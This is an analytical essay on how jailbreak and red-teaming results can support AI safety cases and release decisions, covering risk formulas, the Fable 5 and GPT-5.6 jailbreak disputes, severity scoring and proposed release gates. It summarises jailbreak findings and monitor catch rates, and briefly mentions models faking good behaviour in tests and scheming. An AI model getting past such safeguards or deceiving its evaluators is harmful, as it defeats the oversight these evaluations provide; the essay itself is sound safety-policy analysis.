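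Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes defeaters by the part of the case they challenge. A working jailbreak is a rebutting defeater, because it suggests that the claim is false. Proof that the judge missed harmful replies is an undermining defeater, because it shows that the evidence is unreliable. If the testers attacked an old version of the model, that is an undercutting defeater, because their results may be accurate but don't support a claim about the new version.

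An attack search is therefore a search for rebutting defeaters, and a useful check on people who want their case to succeed. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), assurance-case writers' preference for evidence that fits their existing beliefs has contributed to severe accidents. But a search can also make a case look more thorough than it is, for example if developers run an outdated attack against a new model and report that it failed. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which have this effect, and asks developers to record why they dismissed each doubt.

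### The AI Security Institute's principles

In February 2025 the AI Security Institute proposed a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse, which it summarized in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so.
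2. List the safeguards. Some block harmful behaviour, some keep attackers from getting access at all, and some keep the other defences working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. It can come from red-teaming, fixed test sets or automated attack search, and third parties should collect or check some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks may appear after release.
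5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and share the reasoning with outside reviewers.

Automated search is one source of evidence among several in this process. The developer decides how much evidence is enough, which is difficult when the tests measure hours or success rates and the requirement is about harm.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could use attack results as evidence in a safety case. The example concerns a hypothetical model that, without safeguards, could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the model adds no more than a threshold amount $T$ to the harm expected each year.

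The developer starts by measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps toward the harm, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The result is a curve for each red-teamer that shows how many requests they had gotten the model to fulfill after each hour of work.

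Constantly banning red-teamers' accounts would interrupt this test, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. It tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team estimates the right penalty by trying to get new accounts past identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't use. The developer pays red-teamers large sums for success and gives them no shares in the company, since people who would profit from a release have a reason not to find problems. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

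The next step turns this effort into a lower chance of causing harm. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be the chance that a novice succeeds after spending time $t$ on the project with an unprotected model. If novices make $Q$ requests per day, and getting past the safeguards for $r$ requests takes an extra $E(r)$ days, then the chance with safeguards is given by

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q).$$

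For example, a novice who makes five requests a day needs 20 days to make 100 requests. If the safeguards add 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had on day 20. A novice willing to spend only 40 days gives up before then.

Expected harm per year combines that chance with estimates of how many people will try and how long they will persist:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

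Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the damage from a successful attempt, and $f_T$ is the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend. The harm due to the model is the difference between two such totals, $U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$, where $R_{\text{none}}$ uses the chance of success without the AI model. (The paper's formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ instead uses the curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.) The developer releases the model only if $U$ is below $T$.

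Testing continues after release. The red team looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as real attackers would, and the developer recalculates the risk. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues justify this deadline with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Because an attempt to cause harm takes weeks or months, the simulated risk doesn't cross the threshold until three months later. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause the harm in a few days. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to try, which seems optimistic for one that becomes famous.

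Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. Attacks on the safeguards provide only some of the inputs to the calculation. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the method as one possible way to make such a case.

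### From a failed search to acceptable risk

The argument from a failed search, or one that succeeded only at great cost, to acceptable risk needs at least five premises:

1. The testers are at least as strong as the real attackers.
2. The system they tested is the one people can use.
3. The judge recognizes the help that leads to harm.
4. The result will last as attacks improve.
5. Attackers who must spend more cause less harm.

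If an argument has five independent premises, each with a 90% chance of being true, there is a 59% chance that all five are true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied the same calculation to a seven-part fragment of a real safety case template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They found that a developer would need 99.3% confidence in every part to be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, and they expect this to be very hard to achieve. Several independent arguments for the same claim could lower that requirement.

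Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept that testing can measure misuse risk if testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, but they think it extremely likely that current testers miss important ones. In one benchmark they cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With better tools built around it, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anthropic writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it may in future have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its red-teaming can simulate.

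A developer can respond by making a weaker claim. Clymer and colleagues claim only that their red-teamers are better than novices, and they give the red-teamers at least as much information and money as a novice would have. The claim is plausible for a novice working alone, but novices can copy experts. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, published by the AI Security Institute, works even against the best-defended systems. Red-teamers who can use published attacks will keep up with novices who copy them, but not with a state that keeps its methods secret. By October 2026 Anthropic had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with its bug bounties, using the same eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. This comparison is a good check against the people who enter bounties, but it is little evidence of how the system compares with a state's experts.

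Even an excellent jailbreak test of a public product can miss another route to the same model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological and chemical weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Jailbreak tests of the public product could not have shown whether those exchanges were safe.

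This premise is easier to check than the others. A developer can list every route to the model, send a message that should trigger the classifiers through each one, and rerun known attacks on the final version. Small differences between the test and the real system still need a justification. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer patches jailbreaks every 24 hours in real use, but also after every three answered requests during the test. They call this conservative because experts judge that novices can't benefit from more than three answers a day. That judgment would be wrong if an attacker collected a hundred answers before the first patch and used them over the following weeks.

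The model must also behave in use as it did in the test. Clymer and colleagues think a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that would lead it to fake good behaviour in tests and then help novices build weapons. That is a reasonable answer in a safety case about misuse, but it would not be enough in one about what an agent does on its own initiative.

A reply can look dangerous to a judge but add nothing to what a textbook provides, or look ordinary but solve the one problem that had stopped a novice. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should instead measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. In hacking, the text may not even show whether a request is harmful. Anthropic notes that security professionals do many of the same things as criminals, and that the difference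 is who does the work and with what authorization.

The reply is to have the judge decide a narrower question. In Clymer and colleagues' method, the judge decides only whether an answer is as helpful as the unprotected model's. The method separately estimates how much that help increases the chance of harm, and this estimate could draw on the kind of human trials Vaccaro and colleagues want. For hacking, a developer can avoid judging intent by blocking risky actions for everyone. Anthropic expected to do this with Claude Fable 5 until it could limit access to users it knew to be legitimate. Blocking these actions makes the test more reliable, but security professionals lose a useful tool.

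Testers can't try an attack that nobody has invented. Clymer and colleagues therefore make a claim that has to hold for only about a month before the developer checks it again. This is much easier to defend, but it depends on the developer learning of new attacks and responding to them. There is some evidence that developers can do this. In its 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said that testing had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks and that it had effective fixes for all of them.

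Outsiders who find jailbreaks describe a less reliable process. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reports that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables and don't guarantee they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. If a developer dismisses a report, the one-month limit never starts. The reply fails completely for open-weight models, because the developer can't patch or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

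**Effort and harm.** Safeguards can reduce expected harm without stopping every attacker. When a jailbreak takes more effort to find, some attackers will give up, and those who continue will have less time for the rest of their plan and be more likely to lose their accounts or be reported to the police. A committed attacker may still persist, and others may then reuse the jailbreak with little effort. Requiring more effort almost certainly reduces harm at least a little, but how much depends on how many attackers are willing to make that effort, which red-teaming doesn't measure.

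### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that 200 people a year try to use a model to cause a disaster. The developer's red team needed 500 hours to break the safeguards. Anyone who breaks them has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that they couldn't have caused without the model. The developer will accept at most 0.05 extra disasters a year, or one every 20 years. If $s(c)$ is the share of attackers willing to spend at least $c$ hours, the expected number of extra disasters per year is

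$$H = 200 \times s(c) \times 0.01.$$

Suppose also that attackers are willing to spend 100 hours on average, and that the share willing to spend at least $c$ hours falls exponentially, so that $s(c)=e^{-c/100}$. Then 0.67% of attackers persist for 500 hours, which is between one and two people a year. The expected number of disasters is 0.013 a year, or one every 74 years, so the model passes by a wide margin.

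Now suppose the red team missed an easier attack that takes 50 hours. Then 61% of attackers get through, and the expected number of disasters is 1.2 a year, 24 times the limit. Overestimating the attack time tenfold therefore understates the expected harm by a factor of 90.

The increase is this large because few of these attackers are willing to spend much more time than average. If more of them were willing to spend far longer, doubling the hours an attack takes might only halve the share who persist. The table compares the two assumptions, with the second set to match the first at 500 hours.

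| True cost to break | Disasters per year if large budgets are rare | Disasters per year if large budgets are more common |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours | Practically 0 | 0.0013 |
| 500 hours | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 50 hours | 1.2 | 0.13 |

At 50 hours, the model fails under either assumption. Errors of this size are realistic, since a tester who had only the random attacks from Timm and colleagues' study, without the red-teamer's attacks, could have made one.

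The developer could require a margin. With the exponential budgets, the model stays within the limit as long as an attack actually takes at least 370 hours to find. To allow for a tenfold overestimate of that time, the red team would have to find nothing in 3,700 hours, or about two years of full-time work by one person. This margin would not cover errors in the other numbers. If an attack takes 500 hours to find, the model would still exceed the limit if there were 2,000 attackers instead of 200, or if the chance of a disaster were 10% instead of 1%.

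The calculation treats attackers as independent, as Clymer and colleagues' model does. But even with an estimate of 500 hours, there is a 74% chance that at least one of the 200 attackers breaks the safeguards during the year. If that attacker published the jailbreak and nobody fixed it, all 200 could use it, and the expected number of disasters would rise to two a year. The speed of the developer's response could therefore matter more than whether the estimate was 500 hours or 300.

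Researchers have tried to replace invented numbers like these with estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyber risk, built from the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. Human experts and language models acting as experts estimated how AI changes each factor, using benchmark scores as a guide. The estimates have uncertainty ranges, which a safety case would need to reflect in its conclusion.

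### How much of the case should rest on attacks

Clymer and colleagues come closest to making attack results the main evidence. Their red-team curves measure the safeguards directly, and a new jailbreak immediately changes the estimated risk, so a developer knows in advance what result would require it to act. But as the example above shows, the conclusion can depend heavily on numbers that no attack can measure, so even here attack results alone can't support it.

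Others think attack results can only refute a safety claim. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers shouldn't rely on tests as their main way of ensuring safety, because tests can't supply an upper bound on what a model can do. Their argument is strongest for a model that might act against its developers, because testers would have to bring out everything the model could do. For misuse, testers only have to do better than human attackers, which Barnett and Thiergart accept is possible in principle. Treating attack results only as refutations also leaves out the evidence that a failed search can provide under Kaur's formula.

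Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, treat testing as one part of a much longer safety argument, as bird-strike tests on propellers are in aviation. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. An AI safety case should likewise cover choices about training data, design and monitoring, from the start of development until the model is retired. A case assembled at the end to justify a release risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving whatever the developer has built.

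This is the most convincing of the three views, but the other strands are weaker for AI than for aircraft. Developers usually test a model after training to find out whether the method made it safer. Feakins and colleagues' example of risk reduction is a method that cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%, as measured in tests. Evidence about training may therefore share the weaknesses of the attack results it is meant to support. Identity checks, account bans and monitoring after the fact add more to a safety case because they can still work when a jailbreak succeeds. A 2026 risk report by Anthropic considers evidence about universal jailbreaks alongside such safeguards.

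Kaur suggests a way to stop developers from overstating how much confidence their combined evidence supports. If each source of evidence had a calculable limit on how far it could shift belief, a safety case whose stated confidence exceeded what the combined limits allowed would be unsound. Kaur has worked out such a limit only for fixed benchmarks, and isn't sure the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

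People also disagree about whether developers should argue for safety at all. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt warns that writing a safety case encourages researchers to look for reasons why a model is safe, especially if the company would release it anyway. He prefers a risk report that collects the evidence on both sides, with comments from independent reviewers. Such a report would describe the jailbreaks that worked and how long they took to fix, as well as the final search that found nothing.

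The obvious drawback is that a company could treat a lack of clear evidence of danger as permission to go ahead. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones. Greenblatt also suggests that the developer write a safety case and that the risk report include it with the reviewers' criticisms, which would keep some of the burden on the developer.

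## Using attack results to decide on release

A developer whose testers find a jailbreak can block the release, add safeguards, limit who gets access, or release the model while disclosing the weakness and monitoring for misuse. Developers often combine these responses. Each one requires different knowledge about the attack and has different drawbacks.

| Response | What the developer has to know | Main cost |
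|---|---|---|
| Block the release | That serious harm is likely and no quick fix exists | Nobody gets the model's benefits |
| Add safeguards | How to reproduce the attack | Legitimate users get more refusals |
| Limit access | Who needs the risky abilities and how to check their identity | The checks exclude some people who would use the model well |
| Disclose and monitor | How fast it can notice and fix new attacks | Some misuse may happen before the fix |

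One reproducible jailbreak is enough reason to improve a safeguard, but it is a weak reason to block a release, because testers eventually find a jailbreak in nearly every model. Two releases in summer 2026 led to opposite decisions, although the evidence against the second model was arguably stronger.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

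Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

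The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for and fix security problems, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious, describing the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so its case is hard to assess.

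The retests are good evidence that the reported output gave attackers almost nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because the same prompt might do more harm than the report shows. The reported flaws were simple enough for weaker models to find, so a fuller test would have used the technique on targets that only Mythos 5 could break. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

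The dispute was also about how much Fable 5 blocks by default. Anthropic sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can get past the margin without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in this minor category. It considers narrow jailbreaks that unlock one harmful behaviour more serious, and universal jailbreaks the most serious.

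A wide safety margin, which restricts more requests, makes counts of jailbreaks misleading. If a model helps anyone who asks it to look for software flaws, there is no safeguard to bypass, so nobody reports a jailbreak. Fable 5 restricted such requests, so getting the same help from it counted as a security failure.

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so outsiders can't tell how much the change affects legitimate users. The 99% figure covers one known attack and doesn't show how long it would take to find a different wording that works. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,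 a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, weakness in the old safeguards can't explain the recall.

Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over a single narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. It did not object in principle to governments blocking releases. Two days before the order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for the release of models to be "blocked or reversed" if they didn't meet high safety standards. Anthropic objected that this order had not come from a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

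### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic attributes part of the confusion to the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a framework that scores each jailbreak on four criteria. The last two columns below apply these criteria to two cases, based on published accounts. These are rough assessments, not official scores.

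| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 | The Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help well beyond what existing tools offer | Low, by Anthropic's tests | Probably high |
| Breadth | Success on many kinds of offensive task | Low, by Anthropic's account | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Success in one or two tries | Probably high | Unclear |
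| Discoverability | A technique already available online | High once Anthropic described it | Low, unless someone publishes one |

The draft doesn't specify how to combine the scores, and the method could change which jailbreak looks worse. Suppose each criterion runs from 1 to 5. A famous, easy jailbreak that adds little might score 1, 1, 5 and 5, and a secret, powerful one 4, 4, 2 and 1. Adding the scores makes the famous jailbreak look worse, by 12 to 11, but multiplying them makes the secret one look worse, by 32 to 25. Multiplication seems closer to how harm happens, since an easy jailbreak that provides nothing new doesn't help an attacker. But the secret jailbreak's score would rise fivefold if someone posted it online, so developers should also consider its score after a leak.

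Another problem with capability gain is that it depends on what other tools can do. As rival models improve, the same jailbreak scores lower even if it could cause just as much damage. A series of releases could then raise the risk in steps that each look minor. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this concern about gpt-oss.

Anthropic plans to use the scores to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it will start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the partners also want a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. They need one because FAR.AI requires success on 75% of the requests in a domain, while OpenAI's private testers initially had to show only that an attack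 worked on multiple examples.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, although the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing. OpenAI had first given the model to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the US government's request. Kovacs reports that the company opposed making government clearance a lasting condition of release, because long delays would keep defensive tools from security workers.

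OpenAI based its release decision partly on the model's abilities. In the system card, it reports that GPT-5.6 could find vulnerabilities and write parts of exploits, but in tests couldn't attack a well-defended target from start to finish on its own. OpenAI also judged the model better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It therefore reasoned that wide access would let defenders repair software before attackers had stronger tools, although it expects that opportunity to narrow.

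OpenAI also relied on several layers of safeguards. Severe harm requires many successful steps, and the safeguards can interrupt any of them. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the real-time monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity. If its misses were independent, an attack with three high-risk steps would get all three past the monitor 0.7% of the time. A universal jailbreak undermines this calculation because it can make the monitor miss every step for the same reason. OpenAI would then depend on layers that use different information, such as an account's behaviour over time.

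The third part of the case was that OpenAI could keep fixing the system. It worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the Institute had reported, and it promised continuous automated attacks, further outside testing and a rapid response team. It also set the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, to block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Users can retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

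Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, quotes Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE as saying that patching the Institute's findings blocks those specific attacks but not the whole category. The Institute expects to find similar jailbreaks, which supports this view.

In its public account, OpenAI doesn't say what jailbreak cost or success rate would have stopped the release. A more detailed internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the company's final decision. Outsiders can therefore see OpenAI's reasons but not how much weight it gave each one.

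Kahn judged the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks at least as severe as the one that took Fable 5 offline. This judgment seems right about their breadth, since some supported long tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But the Institute's testers could see more of the safeguards than ordinary attackers can. OpenAI also addressed their attacks before the public release, whereas Amazon's researchers had jailbroken a model already on sale. These differences favour OpenAI, though nobody had said in advance how much they should count.

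### Limited access and Anthropic's pause

Limiting access lets a developer give risky abilities to people who need them. The US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June, before it cleared Fable 5 for the public. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, one tier gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards. Another gives vetted researchers models trained specifically for security work.

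Jailbreak tests are a poor measure of the safety of these programmes, because the developer has already removed many of the safeguards a jailbreak would bypass. Safety depends on choosing the right users and protecting their accounts. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on additional account security to keep access to its most capable cyber models. An attacker might find it easier to steal one of these accounts than to jailbreak the public product, so testers should test for account theft too.

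Anthropic went further in November 2026 and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as keeping safety and security measures in step with development. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

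The pause makes release depend on the quality of the safeguards instead of a date. It applies to new models, so it doesn't change what an attacker can get from those already on sale. A voluntary pause also leaves competitors free to release models with weaker safeguards, which may be one reason Amodei wants legislation. He proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and wants evaluators inside AI companies to have access similar to that of employees. He would also block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

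### What current rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Signatories agree to use safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks and attacks that retrain the model. They also set and explain their own criteria for acceptable risk. The code doesn't specify how many attacks may succeed or what resources a successful one must require.

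Companies write most of the other rules themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces these company policies to September 2023, when a few developers began publishing how they would test for severe risks and respond to them. At a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies.

The three leading developers' frameworks use different tests:

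- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, relies on published risk reports that consider threats and safeguards together.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with High capability.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, calls for a review of the safety case before public launch once a model reaches a critical capability level.

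None of these sets a numerical threshold for resistance to attack. Under each, the company judges whether its safeguards are good enough, with varying amounts of outside review. Three major proposals in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards comes closest to a numerical bar. Timm and colleagues define it as requiring reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no one can reliably use a known or easily found version of a listed jailbreak to get help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. In their tests, "reliably" means meeting the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The standard doesn't specify how much finding one must cost.

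Version 1.0 of the standard covers only attacks that don't adapt to the model's replies, and the team tested only a tiny share of the more than 100 million possible combinations of its building blocks. The standard has no legal force, and FAR.AI stresses that a model that meets it may still be insecure, as the Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate. Failing the standard is more informative than meeting it, because a model that fails lacks defences that other companies already use.

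### The case for a fixed gate

A regulator could use these measurements to set a fixed rule, such as a ban on releasing any model if finding a universal jailbreak for it costs less than a set amount. Testers could prove that a model breaks this rule but not that it complies, because there may always be a cheaper attack they haven't found.

A gate is attractive mainly because it commits a company before there is a product to launch. Without one, a developer that has spent heavily on a model can always find reasons to tolerate the latest jailbreak. A gate would also restrain governments. Under a published gate, officials would have had to show that Amazon's jailbreak was universal and required few resources before they could use it to withdraw Fable 5.

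*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest models within reach. A release gate would force changes to those models, whereas improving the best-defended model does little for overall security. FAR.AI also suggests making its standard a condition for government purchases, which would give companies a reason to comply even without a ban.

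The defences needed to pass a release gate set at this level already exist. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, using methods that developers have described publicly. A company that fails the gate would need time and money to improve its defences, but not a scientific breakthrough.

### Objections to a fixed gate

The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends on the attack toolkit and the formula used. FAR.AI's two measures put the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24 and $206, so if release required a cost of at least $100, the model would fail on one measure and pass on the other. GovAI finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

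Rankings of domains by weakness are more stable than prices. FAR.AI tested Grok and Gemini with random attacks and with attacks chosen by its red-teamer. The two sets of attacks succeeded at very different rates, but the weakest domains were largely the same under both, with a correlation of 0.93. A regulator could therefore require every company to use the same attackers, toolkit and formula, and apply the gate separately to each domain. An overall price could hide differences between domains. From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks fell from ten to zero in biology but was similar or higher in the other four domains.

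A high bar is also expensive to verify. Suppose a tester tries $n$ independent attacks that cost $k$ dollars each, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share that would succeed is about $3/n$, so the expected cost of finding a success is at least

$$\frac{k}{3/n} = \frac{kn}{3}.$$

To show that a model meets a cost threshold for release, the tester has to spend about three times that threshold on attacks without a success. A $100,000 threshold would take about $300,000 of failed attacks in each domain, and the result would cover only attacks drawn from the same pool as those tested.

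A company could game the test by training its model to resist the official attacks while leaving similar ones unfixed. It could also exploit the cutoff for a universal jailbreak. In a domain with 72 requests, a jailbreak must work on at least 54 to count as universal under FAR.AI's test, so blocking one more request could turn a failure into a pass with almost no change in risk. FAR.AI holds some attacks back, which makes it harder to train for the test, and a regulator could also replace the requests regularly.

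Companies would have more reason to hide bad attack results if those results could stop a launch. Gleave describes confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from publishing jailbreaks, and companies with an incentive to downplay how serious the findings are. Tying release to attack results would therefore require testers whom the company can't silence or exclude.

A ban on releasing any model with a universal jailbreak, whatever the jailbreak cost to find, would probably stop every release. It would have stopped GPT-5.6, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6's predecessor. Regulators could instead allow release if finding a jailbreak costs more than a set minimum. But if they choose a minimum that the best current models can meet, it will reflect good practice rather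 than acceptable harm. A $14,000 jailbreak might be tolerable for a model that can write simple malware but far too cheap for one that could help start a pandemic. The minimum would have to rise with the model's abilities, and someone would have to justify each level with an estimate of harm.

The easiest way to pass a release gate is to refuse more requests, but this also blocks legitimate users. As a hypothetical example, suppose a service receives a million coding requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 95 of those while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. A stricter setting might catch 99 but flag 2% of the harmless requests. It would stop four more malicious requests a day and block about 10,000 more legitimate ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted more false alarms to strengthen their cyber safeguards. A gate should limit refusals of harmless requests as well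 as successful attacks, because otherwise a model that refused everything would pass.

These objections count more against approving a model because the price of breaking it is high than against delaying one because the price is low. If testers can break a model cheaply with known methods, regulators have good reason to delay its general release until the developer fixes it. The developer could give vetted users access in the meantime. If testers can't break the model cheaply, the release decision still requires evidence about the model's abilities, its likely attackers and how quickly the developer can respond.

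### Hosted models and open weights

A release gate can be less strict for hosted models, because the developer can add a classifier, suspend accounts or withdraw the model after release. Anthropic, working with the US government, blocked the Fable 5 technique in less than three weeks. Regulators could let a hosted model stay on the market after someone finds an easy jailbreak, as long as the developer fixes it by a deadline and tests the fix against new variations.

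None of this works once people have downloaded a model's weights. They can remove the filters, write the start of the model's reply themselves, or retrain the model. Timm and colleagues tested only hosted models. For open-weight models, a release gate based on the price of a jailbreak prompt would measure the wrong thing, because brief retraining can undo safeguards that resist prompts well.

The decision to release open weights should instead depend on what the model can do after malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI tested for gpt-oss. This could block any open model with sufficiently dangerous abilities, even one that reliably refuses harmful requests. Researchers and small companies that rely on open models would bear much of the burden. But the developer can't correct a mistake after release, so the test has to allow for better attackers and cheaper computation for as long as people are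 likely to use the weights.
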